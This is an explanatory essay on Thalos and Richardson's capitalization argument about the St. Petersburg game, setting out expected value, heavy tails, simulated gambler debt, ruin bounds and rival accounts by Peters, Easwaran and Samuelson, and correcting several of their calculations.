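# Thalos and Richardson on capital and the St. Petersburg game

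## What is the St. Petersburg game, and why do Thalos and Richardson say it has no fair price?

The St. Petersburg game is a gamble on a fair coin and one of the oldest problems in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The player pays an entry fee and tosses the coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives 2^n dollars, so heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on without limit. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, described a version with a die in a 1713 letter, and Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The name comes from the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a proposed solution in 1738, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

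The expected value of a gamble is the sum of all its payouts, each multiplied by its probability. In this game, every line of the payout table adds the same amount to that sum.

| First heads on toss | Payout | Probability | Payout × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 1/2 | $1 |
| 2 | $4 | 1/4 | $1 |
| 3 | $8 | 1/8 | $1 |
| 4 | $16 | 1/16 | $1 |
| 10 | $1,024 | 1/1,024 | $1 |
| n | 2^n dollars | 1/2^n | $1 |

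The table has no last line, so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. Algebra gives the same result. Suppose the game were worth v dollars. Half the time the player gets $2 at once. Otherwise, after one tail, she faces the same game with every payout doubled, which is worth 2v. So v = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2v = 1 + v, and no finite v satisfies this equation.

Someone who goes by expected value alone should therefore pay any finite fee for a single play, even her life savings. Yet she will win $2 half the time and no more than $4 three times out of four. Thalos and Richardson (2013), in *Capitalization in the St. Petersburg Game*, call the rule behind this advice the expectation principle, which is to choose between options by their expected utility alone, where utility is how much an outcome is worth to the chooser. They argue that the seller and the player are both rational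 to refuse any fee above about $4, for different reasons, and that no fee is fair to both.

### The answers they reject

Daniel Bernoulli answered that a gambler should add up what the money is worth to her, and that each further dollar is worth less than the one before. He proposed measuring that worth by the logarithm of the prize. Heads on toss n then has a utility of n × log 2, the probability-weighted total is 2 × log 2, or log 4, and the game is worth the same as $4 in hand. That is close to what people say they would pay. But in 1934 Karl Menger showed that larger prizes bring the paradox back. Robert Martin, in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives an example in which heads on toss n pays 10 to the power 2^n dollars. The base-10 logarithm of that prize is 2^n, so the probability-weighted sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 + .... The modern version of the game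 pays 2^n units of utility instead of money.

A ceiling on utility would block Menger's argument, because no prize could be worth more than a fixed amount. Thalos and Richardson reject such a ceiling, as Martin does, because a man with all the wealth he can use may still want his friends to be as fortunate, and then strangers, with no obvious stopping point. They add that a ceiling of $16 million would make the game worth about $25. To lower that to the $4 or so that people bid, the ceiling would have to be perhaps $1,000, which they find very implausible.

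The $16 million figure is right, but the $1,000 figure is not. With a ceiling of 2^m dollars, each of the first m tosses adds $1 to the game's expected value. The coin gets past toss m with probability 1/2^m, and the player then receives 2^m dollars, which adds another $1, for a total of m + 1 dollars. An expected value of $4 therefore requires a ceiling of $8 (m = 3): 1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/4 × $8 = $4. A ceiling of $1,000 gives about $11. The error doesn't weaken Thalos and Richardson's case, because it is even harder to believe that someone would see no extra value in winning more than $8.

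Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, collected 220 hypothetical bids and 20 with real money, in a game whose payouts began at $1, half the usual size. The median bids were $1.50 and $1.75, equivalent to $3 and $3.50 in the game described here. Hayden and Platt concluded that the mean is a poor summary of so lopsided a gamble, that its expected value is undefined rather than infinite, and that no bid can therefore conflict with theory. Thalos and Richardson call this too hasty, since it doesn't explain why so few people offer much more than $5. The claim that the expected value is undefined is also mathematically doubtful, because all the payouts are positive and the sum therefore grows without limit in whatever order it is added. Mathematicians normally call such an expectation infinite and keep "undefined" for cases where gains and losses both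 diverge.

### Why the average never settles

Thalos and Richardson's own answer starts from how the gamble's outcomes are distributed. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, you get 50 heads on average, and the chance of getting many more falls quickly. You get 60 or more about once in 35 attempts, 70 or more about once in 25,000, and 80 or more less than once in a billion. High and low counts offset each other, so the average over many repetitions approaches 50.

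St. Petersburg payouts thin out much more slowly. Doubling the payout only halves its probability, so the chance of winning at least $1,024 is 1 in 512, and the chance of winning at least $2,048 is still 1 in 1,024. Statisticians call this a heavy tail: very large outcomes are rare, but not rare enough for the average to settle. (Thalos and Richardson at one point contrast a power law, the mathematical form of this tail, with a random process. The tosses are random in both cases. What differs is how fast the probability falls as the outcome grows.)

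In *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (2015), Da Silva and Matsushita simulated one billion plays of a version that starts at one coin. The luckiest play paid 2^30 coins, or about 1.07 billion, which by itself raised the average over all the plays by more than a coin. Thalos and Richardson reproduce two long runs of the same kind, 10 million plays by Liebovitch and Scheurle in 2000 and 30 million by Rodriguez in 2006. The running average in these runs tends to climb as play continues, whereas in the coin-counting game it flattens out. The climb is uneven because the average starts low and then leaps when an improbable, huge payout arrives, as Martin describes in a later revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

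We can estimate roughly how fast the average payoff climbs by considering 1,024 plays together as an ensemble, meaning a finite batch of plays. About 512 of them should end on toss 1 and pay $2 each, for a total of $1,024. About 256 should end on toss 2 and pay $4 each, which also totals $1,024. This goes on up to toss 10, where about one play pays $1,024. Ten lots of $1,024 spread over 1,024 plays come to $10 a play. This estimate leaves out plays that last more than 10 tosses, but an ensemble of this size contains none of those about 37% of the time. In general, the typical average for N plays is about log2 N dollars, where log2 N is the number of times one must double 1 to reach N.

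William Feller proved a precise version of this in 1945. His theorem, as Gut and Martin-Löf (2015) state it in *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited*, is that the total payout of N plays divided by N × log2 N tends to 1 in probability as N grows. Thalos and Richardson rely instead on simulations by Rodriguez, who ran many ensembles of 1,000 plays and many of 100,000 and plotted the average payout of each. The most common average was only about $7 higher in the large ensembles, close to the difference of log2 100, or about $6.60, that the formula predicts. Thalos and Richardson also repeat Rodriguez's remark that a theoretical analysis of finite ensembles is conspicuously missing. That is fair for the full distribution at a given N, but Feller had proved the main trend sixty years earlier.

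The most common average is not the median, however. In *Is there a fair price in St. Petersburg repeated games*, the economist Ruggero Paladini (2020) tested a formula by Foley that puts the median average at about log2 N + 2.53. His simulations of ensembles from 16 to 65,536 plays agreed closely with the formula. More than half of his ensembles averaged over a dollar above log2 N, and only about 9% averaged over a dollar below it. The averages also vary widely. When the naturalist Buffon had a boy play the game 2,048 times in the eighteenth century, the average was $9.82, compared with a log2 N of 11. A modern repetition with the same number of plays averaged more than $18.

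| Plays | Most common average (log2 N) | Median average (log2 N + 2.53) | Cost of all plays at log2 N each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $4.00 | $6.53 | $64 |
| 250 | $7.97 | $10.50 | about $1,990 |
| 1,000 | $9.97 | $12.50 | about $9,970 |
| 100,000 | $16.61 | $19.14 | about $1.66 million |

The expected average payout is still infinite for an ensemble of any size, even a single play. Only the result a player is likely to see rises with N. So when Thalos and Richardson write that small ensembles have low means, they are talking about typical results. A defender of the expectation principle can accept every number in the table and still ask why typical results should matter more than the expected value. Thalos and Richardson reply that weighting each outcome by its probability makes sense for someone who will play long enough to meet the outcomes in roughly those proportions, and that a person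 who plays once, or a few hundred times, will not.

### The seller and the player

Thalos and Richardson argue that the seller is in a different position. One customer playing a million times is the same to the seller as a million customers playing once each, because all the payouts come from the same funds. A seller who accepts every customer has in effect agreed to an unlimited number of games, and the typical average payout grows without limit as the number of games increases. They conclude that no finite fee is acceptable to the seller.

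At a fee of $20, Paladini's median implies that the seller is as likely as not to be behind after about 180,000 plays. At $40 the same point comes after about 190 billion plays, more than twenty for every person alive, so the argument depends heavily on play continuing "without limit". Even before the average payout climbs that high, a single payout could use up all the fees collected so far. After N plays at a fee of f dollars, the seller has taken in N × f dollars, and the chance that any given play pays at least that much is between 1/(N × f) and 2/(N × f). Over N plays, the chance of at least one such payout is roughly 1/f to 2/f. For a $40 fee that is about 2.5% to 5%, and selling more plays does not reduce it, although volume does protect an ordinary casino.

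The player has the opposite problem. She would like a large ensemble, because the typical average is higher, but she has to pay for it. Thalos and Richardson's central concept is capitalization, the amount a gambler is prepared to stake on a gamble, over one play or many. If she stakes each dollar once, $2,000 buys 1,000 plays at $2, with a typical average of about $10, which is a bargain. At $8 she pays more for each play and can afford fewer of them. The same money buys 250 plays, and the typical average is about $8. Thalos and Richardson's simulations of how far a player falls behind before first getting ahead make her position look worse still. For one or two plays they put the average payout very close to $2. That is a little low for two plays, since half of all pairs average $3 or less, but a player who pays much more than $4 for so few plays will usually lose money.

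These facts suggest a sliding scale of prices, which Thalos and Richardson consider. The seller would sell plays only in batches, each batch to one player, and would price each play at the typical average payout for a batch of that size. This is essentially Feller's solution, a fee that depends on the number of plays. Hayden and Platt's subjects seem to have found the idea appealing, since when offered 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 repeats, they bid more per play for the longer series.

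Thalos and Richardson grant that this scheme may be the most reasonable one for the buyer, but they think neither side will like it. Batches with attractive averages cost the player thousands or millions of dollars, as the last column of the table above shows. The seller's problem is that the price is based on each customer's batch rather than on all the plays sold. Suppose 100 customers each buy 1,000 plays at $10. Most of them will average close to $10 per play or somewhat more. But the seller has sold 100,000 plays, whose typical average is about $16.60, because a few customers will have won enormously. The typical loss is about $660,000 on takings of $1 million. Charging the median does not solve this, because, as Paladini points out, the seller stands to lose far more than the player even when both have equal chances of coming out ahead.

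Thalos and Richardson call a price fair if both sides can accept it on the same set of criteria. They argue that no such set exists for this game. The seller has to consider an unlimited ensemble, while the player considers the one she can pay for, and players with different amounts to stake will calculate differently. More generally, they conclude that a market has to arrive at a fee that suits both parties, and nobody can derive it from a single computation. Anyone who believes that everything has a fair price will still find the game paradoxical.

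### Does a real seller face an unlimited loss?

The seller's half of this argument depends on a seller who can owe any amount, but real sellers have limited funds. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the game is a liar, since he pretends to have an indefinitely large bank. If the bank can pay at most 2^m dollars, the arithmetic used above for a ceiling on utility applies to the money itself, and the expected value is m + 1 dollars. The game is worth $21 with a limit of about $1 million (2^20), $31 with a limit of about $1 billion, and $41 with a limit of about $1.1 trillion. Once the expected value is finite, the ordinary law of large numbers holds, and a seller who charges a dollar more than m + 1 will come out ahead in the long run.

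Admittedly, a seller needs many plays to rely on the $1 profit margin. The variance of one play with a limit of 2^m dollars is close to 3 × 2^m, so the standard error of the average payout falls to $1 only after about 3 million plays with the $1 million limit, and about 3 billion with the $1 billion limit. A seller who wants to live on that margin therefore needs large reserves. Thalos and Richardson make this point about capitalization themselves, but they do not apply it to the seller. A seller who needs large reserves can still have an acceptable price.

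A limit on the player's capital can also make a gamble fair. Martin-Löf (2007), in *An analysis of two modifications of the Petersburg game*, considers a gambler who doubles the stake after every tail and so, with unlimited money, wins 1 unit for certain. If she has only enough for c tosses, she wins 1 with probability 1 − 1/2^c and loses 2^c − 1 with probability 1/2^c. Her expected gain is then zero, so the game is fair by the ordinary standard.

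The usual reply to the finite-bank objection is that the question was about the unlimited game. Martin wrote that the limited games "are not St. Petersburg". A seller can sincerely make an offer that he might be unable to honour. He might pay a huge win in credit or raise the money after the toss, since the sum he owes will always be finite. Hájek and Smithson add that the expected value remains infinite if there is any probability above zero that the seller will keep his promise.

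This reply seems right as a defence of the paradox, but it does little to help Thalos and Richardson. They set out to explain why nobody sells or buys the game in the real world, where every seller has a finite bank. A casino can name a price for the version of the game it could actually offer. The seller's exposure is unlimited only in the idealized game, and the absence of real casinos offering that game is not evidence of anything. Martin also observed that casinos decline the game because they conclude, using the ordinary theory of choice, that it would sooner or later bankrupt them. A seller who refuses every finite fee for a gamble with an infinite expected cost is following the expectation principle, so the refusal cannot count against that principle.

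Even with a price, the game might have no buyers. Hayden and Platt also asked for bids on capped versions, where the house's ability to pay is not in doubt. Rescaled to payouts that start at $2, the caps ran from $16 to $65,536 and the expected values from $5 to $17. The median bid was $3 or $4 for every version. A seller with $65,536 to back each play could run a sound business by charging a little over $17, provided people would pay that much.

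## How much capital does a player need to break even?

Thalos and Richardson's main evidence on the player's side is a computer simulation of debt, which they used because they saw no way to calculate the figure directly. They fixed an entry fee, had a simulated player repeat the game until she was ahead by at least $1, and recorded her maximum debt before breaking even, meaning the furthest she had fallen behind. They did this 10,000 times at each fee and averaged the results.

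The average maximum debt was under $10 at a fee of $2, under $100 at $4, about $1,000 at $6, about $5,000 at $8 and over $100,000 at $11. Thalos and Richardson describe this rise as exponential and contrast it with the slow growth of the average payout.

Thalos and Richardson consider a gambler with $2,000, who can buy 250 plays at $8 each. They compare the average payout for that many plays with the debt she can expect to run up. She can expect to fall about $5,000 behind before she gets ahead, which is more than she has. They conclude that the game is not a good way for her to grow her money. By the same reasoning, someone with less than $100 will not want to play at $4.

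Thalos and Richardson make a mistake in the $4 example. They write that someone with $4,000, who can buy 1,000 plays with an average payout of about $10, stands to make $40,000. But 1,000 plays at $10 return $10,000, a profit of $6,000 after fees. They seem to have multiplied the stake by ten instead of the number of plays. The mistake makes the game look better than it is, so their case against playing doesn't depend on it.

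### The printed program plays a smaller game

The Java program in Thalos and Richardson's appendix differs from their description in two ways. It makes 1,000 runs at each fee, not 10,000. More importantly, it sets the payout to 1 before the first toss and doubles it after each tail. It therefore pays $1 for heads on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on, which is half what the game is supposed to pay.

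Halving the payouts is equivalent to doubling the fee and then halving every amount. Paying $6 in the program is therefore like paying $12 in the described game, but with debts half as large. Likewise, $8 in the program corresponds to $16, and $11 to $22.

The program that produced the published figures may have differed from the printed one. The printed program works through every whole-dollar fee from $0 to $29. At $29, the typical average payout would reach the fee only after about 2^58 plays (roughly 3 × 10^17), and it is hard to believe that anyone ran the program to the end. So we can't tell from the printed code which game the published figures describe, and we need a check that doesn't depend on the code.

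### A limit on the debt

Let X be the player's net result from one play, the payout minus the fee. For a small positive number t, the player has a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by e^(−tX) after each play, so losses raise it and wins lower it. When she is D dollars behind, her score is e^(tD).

If t is small enough that the average of e^(−tX) is at most 1, the score is a non-negative supermartingale, meaning that it is never negative and doesn't grow on average, however long she plays. By Ville's inequality, as stated in *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026), the chance that such a quantity ever reaches a level u is at most its starting average divided by u. Here the starting average is 1 and the level is e^(tD), so the chance that the player is ever D dollars behind is at most e^(−tD).

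Insurance mathematicians have long used the same bound for the chance that claims exhaust an insurer's reserves. Meilijson (2008), in *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk*, discusses it for walks whose steps have light tails. The bound still works for the St. Petersburg game because the game has a heavy tail only on the winning side, where a huge win makes e^(−tX) nearly zero.

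For a fee of $6, t = 0.02 works:

| Payout | Net result X | Probability | e^(−0.02X) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −$4 | 1/2 | 1.0833 | 0.5416 |
| $4 | −$2 | 1/4 | 1.0408 | 0.2602 |
| $8 | +$2 | 1/8 | 0.9608 | 0.1201 |
| $16 | +$10 | 1/16 | 0.8187 | 0.0512 |
| $32 | +$26 | 1/32 | 0.5945 | 0.0186 |
| $64 | +$58 | 1/64 | 0.3135 | 0.0049 |
| $128 or more | +$122 or more | 1/64 | 0.0872 or less | 0.0007 |

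The products add up to 0.9973, which is below 1 as required. Adding up the bound on the chance, e^(−tD), over all values of D gives a bound on the average debt of 1/t, or $50. The program records the debt after the player pays the fee and before she receives the payout, so we add one more fee. With a $6 fee, the average maximum debt therefore cannot exceed $56. The same calculation gives these limits for the other fees.

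| Fee | t | Average of e^(−tX) | Highest possible average debt | Published average debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0.14 | 0.9952 | $11 | under $100 |
| $6 | 0.02 | 0.9973 | $56 | about $1,000 |
| $8 | 0.0045 | 0.9998 | $230 | about $5,000 |
| $11 | 0.0005 | 0.99995 | $2,011 | over $100,000 |

(At $2 no calculation is needed. The smallest payout returns the whole fee, so the player is never more than $2 behind.)

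At fees of $6 and above, the published debts are at least eighteen times too large for the game that Thalos and Richardson describe, and bad luck over thousands of runs can't account for the gap. The debts are possible in the printed program's game, which has payouts half as large. The limits in that game are about $2,000 at a fee of $6, $32,000 at $8 and $2 million at $11, and the published figures are below all three. The published figures most likely came from a program that started the payout at $1.

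After the correction, the limit still rises exponentially, roughly doubling with each dollar added to the fee in the described game. This is expected, because the typical average payout rises by a dollar only when the number of plays doubles, so a player who starts badly needs about twice as long to recover. The correction does change the range of fees at which the debt becomes serious.

### Debt, ruin and profit

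The gambler with $2,000 is in a much better position at $8 a play than Thalos and Richardson thought. She runs out of money for another play only if she falls more than $1,992 behind, and the chance that this ever happens is at most e^(−0.0045 × 1,992), or about 0.013%. So she has a better than 99.98% chance of getting ahead before she runs out of money. At $4 a play, a player with only $40 has a better than 99% chance of getting ahead before running out.

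Even if the published average debt of $5,000 were right, it would not show that a gambler with $2,000 is likely to fail. The gambler needs to know the chance of ruin, which can be very different for the same average. Suppose that one player in a hundred falls $500,000 behind and the rest hardly fall behind at all. The average debt is then about $5,000, yet $2,000 is enough for 99 players out of 100. If instead every player falls about $5,000 behind, the average is the same but $2,000 is never enough.

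We can use the bound to find the capital that keeps the chance of ruin to 1% or less. About $236 is enough at a fee of $6, $1,030 at $8, $9,200 at $11 and $4.7 million at $20. Thalos and Richardson are therefore right that an ordinary player lacks the capital to play the game repeatedly at a high fee. But for someone with $2,000, the difficulty starts at a fee of around $11, not at $4 or $8. At $11, the bound allows a chance of ruin of up to 37%.

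Breaking even is also a poor measure of success. A player who risks thousands and stops as soon as she is $1 ahead has made a trivial profit, but she counts the same in the simulation as someone who won a million on her last play. A gambler who wants to double her money needs to know the chance of reaching that target. At $8, a player with $2,000 has a more than 99.98% chance of doubling it if she can play long enough, because the bound of 0.013% covers all future plays, not only those before she first gets ahead, and her average payout keeps rising as she plays. By the median that Paladini tested, she has about an even chance of being at least $4,500 ahead after 1,000 plays.

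The player can afford those 1,000 plays because she pays for later ones out of her winnings. Thalos and Richardson limit her to 250 plays by having her stake each dollar only once, but the player in their simulation reuses her winnings. Their worked case combines an average payout calculated under one rule with a debt calculated under the other.

None of this applies to someone offered a single play, because she either has the fee or doesn't, and she has no later plays in which to recover it. So Thalos and Richardson's case against paying more than about $4 for one or two plays has to rest on the small payout the player is likely to get, not on the debt figures.

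### Fees that depend on wealth

Thalos and Richardson say that they can't locate the turning point at which the game stops being worth playing, because that depends on how much capital people have. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility does give a turning point for each level of wealth. The player compares the logarithm of her wealth before the game with the probability-weighted logarithm of her wealth after it, and the highest acceptable fee is the one that makes the two equal. For a player with wealth w who pays a fee of c, that is the value of c at which the following sum is zero:

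(1/2) ln((w − c + 2)/w) + (1/4) ln((w − c + 4)/w) + (1/8) ln((w − c + 8)/w) + ...

The fee limit is about $7.80 for someone with $100, $10.95 with $1,000, $11.94 with $2,000 and just under $21 with $1 million. Each doubling of wealth adds about a dollar to the limit. The debt figures follow the same pattern in reverse, with each dollar added to the fee doubling the capital required.

The physicist Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, derived the same formula without assuming anything about utility. (His payouts start at $1, so the figures above are adjusted to the game described here.) Each play multiplies the player's wealth by (w − c + payout)/w. The average growth factor per play, after T plays, is the T-th root of the product of these factors. As T increases, the frequency of each payout approaches its probability, and the logarithm of the average growth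 factor approaches the sum above. If this sum is positive, her wealth grows over time and she should play. Peters insists that this does not justify logarithmic utility. In his view, the logarithm appears because wealth compounds, regardless of how useful the player finds money.

Peters, like Thalos and Richardson, objects to the expectation principle on the grounds that an average over all possible outcomes is of no use to a person who will live through only one sequence of them. Peters's version has the advantage of yielding a definite price. Under it, the gambler with $2,000 should accept a fee of $8 and refuse one of $12. She should also reconsider after every play, so at a fee of $11 she would stop once her wealth fell to about $1,030. The player in Thalos and Richardson's simulation keeps going however deep in debt she is.

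I find the derivation less convincing for this game than for investment.

The fee is a fixed sum, so a player who has doubled her wealth stakes half the proportion she staked before, and the growth factors change from one play to the next. Peters acknowledges this and replies that over a long enough time the player will face equivalent decisions again. In a later paper, *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), he also acknowledges that compounding is an added assumption, and that a different assumption about how wealth changes would replace the logarithm with another function. If a player repeats the game at a fixed fee, her gains and losses add up instead of compounding, and no finite fee is too high for someone with enough capital and time.

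Peters also uses his criterion to answer Menger, who had argued that logarithmic utility fails once the prizes are large enough. In Menger's example, heads on toss n pays w × e^(2^n) − w dollars, where w is the player's wealth. Peters points out that even the worst outcome pays more than six times that wealth, so the player could stake everything she owns and still be certain of a gain. This is a good reply to Menger's example, but it does not cover a game that pays nothing unless the first ten tosses are all tails, and pays Menger's prizes after that. The sum is still infinite, so the criterion recommends paying any fee that leaves the player with at least a cent, for a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning anything. Peters accepts advice of this kind because he assumes that the player can recover her losses by playing equivalent games as often as she likes, an assumption that does not hold for someone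 who gets only one play.

### A fixed number of plays, or freedom to continue

In *A Guide to the Risk-Averse Gambler and Resolving the St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematicians Martinez and Zeilberger (2023) ask how many plays a gambler should insist on before she starts. They dismiss the infinite game as meaningless and cap the number of tosses. They call their main example a six-round game, though by their payout table the coin is tossed at most five times. It costs 5 ducats to play, pays at most 32, and has an expected value of 6. A gambler who plays once has a three in four chance of losing money.

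For longer series they calculated the exact chance of finishing ahead. They wrote the possible results of one play as a polynomial, with the net results as exponents and the probabilities as coefficients. They then raised it to the power of the number of plays and added up the coefficients of the terms with positive exponents. The chance is 0.909 after 100 plays, 0.973 after 200 and 0.99999 after 1,000. Two simulations of the 100-play series, with 1,000 repetitions each, had given 0.915 and 0.920.

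This is closer than an average debt to what a cautious player wants to know. It also makes the capital requirement easy to state. No play loses more than 3 ducats, so 99 plays lose at most 297. The last fee requires 5 more, so 302 ducats will cover 100 plays whatever happens. Martinez and Zeilberger note that some favourable gambles need so many plays that the gambler should refuse them.

Their gambler commits to a number of plays in advance, while the player in Thalos and Richardson's simulation stops when she chooses. In *Strong and weak expectations*, the philosopher Easwaran (2008) used the Pasadena game to show how much this difference can matter. In that game, the player wins 2^n/n units if the first heads comes on an odd toss n and loses 2^n/n if it comes on an even one. The game's expected value depends on the order in which one adds the terms. A game has a strong expectation if the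 running average settles on some value with probability 1 as play continues. It has a weak expectation if, for a large enough number of plays fixed in advance, the average is very likely to be close to some value. The Pasadena game has no strong expectation, but it has a weak one of about 0.69, and Easwaran proposed this as the fair price of a single play.

The proposal can't price the St. Petersburg game, whose average payout eventually exceeds any finite figure. Alexander (2011) disputed the proposal even where it does give a price, using a modified Pasadena game in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth.

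In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Easwaran observes that if a player can decide after each play whether to go on, she can almost certainly secure "as much profit as she wants", whatever the constant price per play. The same is true of the St. Petersburg game, and Thalos and Richardson's stopping rule allows their player to continue in this way. All of their simulated players eventually get ahead, whether the price is $2 or $11, because the program keeps each one playing until she does.

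That guarantee assumes unlimited credit and unlimited time. With finite capital she may be ruined first, and the bound above limits the chance of that. In practice, borrowers also pay interest. Martin-Löf showed that even with unlimited borrowing, his stake-doubling gambler loses her certain profit if she has to pay interest, and the expected present value of her gain falls to zero. Thalos and Richardson's simulated player borrows whatever she needs interest-free, although at the higher fees she may be in debt for thousands of plays.

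## Can limited capital justify refusing one of two gambles with equal expected value?

Thalos and Richardson believe that capitalization also matters for ordinary gambles, whose average payouts do converge. They compare two simple gambles, Left and Right.

| Gamble | Payouts (chances) | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 (80%), 1 (10%), 9 (10%) | 1 | 7.2 |
| Right | 0.6 (60%), 1.6 (40%) | 1 | 0.24 |

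(The variance is the average squared distance of a payout from the expected value.)

Suppose a gambler has set aside 1,000 units of money. At 1 unit per play, she can play either gamble 1,000 times, and Thalos and Richardson think she can reasonably be indifferent between them. They then multiply the price and the prizes by 100, so she can afford only ten plays. They argue that she now has good reason to prefer Right, because ten plays of Left may well leave her with nothing, while ten plays of Right return at least 600 units. She could also reasonably turn down both, since she lacks the capital to double her money.

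But at these prices more capital wouldn't help her double it. An average payout of 1 unit for a price of 1 unit only returns the stake. Thalos and Richardson's own sum for 1,000 plays of Left (100 × 1 + 100 × 9) comes to the 1,000 units the gambler started with. Ten plays of Right at the higher price pay at most 1,600 units, so they can never double her money. Ten plays of Left pay 2,000 or more if she wins the 900-unit prize at least three times, or twice along with at least two prizes of 100. The chance of that is about 11%. A gambler who cares only about doubling her money should therefore pick Left, the gamble that Thalos and Richardson advise against. (If she keeps playing with her winnings she can do better, but never better than 50% on either gamble. Her expected holdings stay at 1,000 units however she plays, and a higher chance of reaching 2,000 would push them above that.)

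Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, repairs the example by halving the price. The gambler now has $500. She can buy 1,000 plays at 50 cents, or ten plays at $50 with prizes a hundred times larger. Ten plays give her these chances:

| Total payout | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 0% |
| $500 or more (no loss) | 65% | 100% |
| $1,000 or more (doubled) | 52% | 62% |
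| $1,500 or more (tripled) | 26% | 0.2% |

Right is now the better way to double $500, but it also pays at least $60 for every $50 staked, so the gambler is comparing a certain profit with a risky one. Her lack of capital doesn't reduce her chance of doubling. With 1,000 plays at 50 cents, that chance is about 50% on either gamble, slightly lower than with ten plays. The extra plays protect her against a very bad result, since 1,000 plays of Left pay within $170 of $1,000 about 95% of the time.

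Thalos understates how much the two gambles differ in variance. She gives variances of 82 for Left and 24 for Right over 100 plays, and calls this a nearly fourfold difference. The figure for Right is correct, but the variance for Left is 720, thirty times that of Right. The correction helps her case, because the average of 1,000 plays of Left is only about as steady as the average of 33 plays of Right.

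### Instruments and luck

Thalos uses these gambles to separate the expectation principle from instrumental reasoning, which is the search for the best means to one's ends. Decision theorists usually treat the two as one. She argues that expected value is a good guide to means only when the outcomes a person will actually get resemble the whole distribution, which she calls the faithfulness condition. Someone who plays Left 1,000 times will get zeros, ones and nines in roughly the right proportions, while someone who plays once will get only one of the three.

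Thalos doesn't say how close the resemblance has to be. Requiring an exact match would be too strict. The chance that ten plays of Left give exactly eight zeros, one 1 and one 9 is about 15%, and the chance of getting exactly those proportions in 1,000 plays is only about 0.2%. The average gets steadier gradually with more plays, and how steady it needs to be presumably depends on what the player stands to lose.

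Thalos's comparison of a hammer and a screwdriver partly addresses this. A poor screwdriver drives a screw badly but rarely ruins the work. A hammer might succeed by luck but carries a substantial risk of wrecking the whole job, so Thalos doesn't count it as an instrument for driving screws at all. In her view, a lottery ticket is a very poor instrument for getting rich, but it counts as a hammer only if the buyer has nothing except the price of the ticket. By that standard, Left isn't a hammer for someone who can spare the $500. Thalos also allows that a person might reasonably use a hammer if it is all she has and the screw must go in. A gambler who urgently needs $1,500 is in that position and should play Left.

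### Valuing the whole package

Defenders of expected utility theory have a strong reply to all this, because they can apply the theory to a series of plays as a whole. Ten plays of Left, for example, are a single option with its own list of possible totals and probabilities, and a person can calculate the expected utility of that option.

Suppose a gambler has $10,000, including the $500, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed. At Thalos's prices, 1,000 small plays of Right are worth about 33 cents more to her than 1,000 small plays of Left. The difference is about $32 for ten plays at $50, and about $230 for one play at $500 with prizes a thousand times the original ones. So she is almost indifferent when she can play many times but clearly prefers Right when she can't, which is the pattern Thalos says the theory fails to account for.

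This doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. Left has the same mean as Right but more widely spread outcomes, so anyone for whom each extra dollar matters less than the one before will prefer Right, whatever the number of plays. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, makes the same point about a certain prize of 1 and a coin flip for 2 or nothing. A utility that counts only whether the gambler reaches a target can also justify preferring one gamble. Her expected utility is her chance of reaching the target, so she picks Right if she wants to double her $500 and Left if she wants to triple it.

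Thalos considers the related objection that anyone who considers variance must have an extra goal, such as caution, that belongs in their utility function. She replies that people may consider variance but don't have to, and that defenders of the theory still have to explain why the mean deserves special status. She also cites the economist Maurice Allais, who thought that people value security for its own sake. Her main complaint is that the theory treats a preference for Right as a taste for safety that is not open to argument. In her view, a gambler who declines Left because she can play only ten times is making a correct judgment about means.

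This answer has some force against the logarithm, which builds an attitude to risk into the value of money. It has much less force against the target, because there the gambler's taste determines only her goal. The probabilities then determine how Left and Right rank, as they should in a judgment about means.

Thalos assumes that the case for expected values depends on playing long enough, but long-run arguments have fallen somewhat out of favour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Many defenders start instead from axioms about preferences, which apply to a single choice as much as to a thousand. One axiom, independence, requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. To reject the conclusion, Thalos has to reject an axiom. She does object to continuity,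 which implies that a person would stake anything at good enough odds, and her example is that nobody should gamble with their children's lives. Yet parents accept a small risk to their children's lives when they drive them to birthday parties. In any case, nothing in the choice between Left and Right conflicts with continuity.

### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson presents a harder case for expected utility in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He offered a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take 100 such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and Stefánsson calculates in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that they have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

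Thalos thinks the colleague reasoned perfectly well, because a hundred bets are a good way to make money and a single bet is a poor one. She adds that he could see the series as a way to double the $10,000 he puts at risk, but she miscalculates. Fifty wins and fifty losses leave him with $15,000, not the $20,000 she gives. To double his money he needs at least 67 wins, and the chance of that is also 1 in 2,300.

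Samuelson proved that his colleague's two answers can't both maximize expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. After 99 bets, he would refuse the 100th. Knowing this, he would treat the 99th as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

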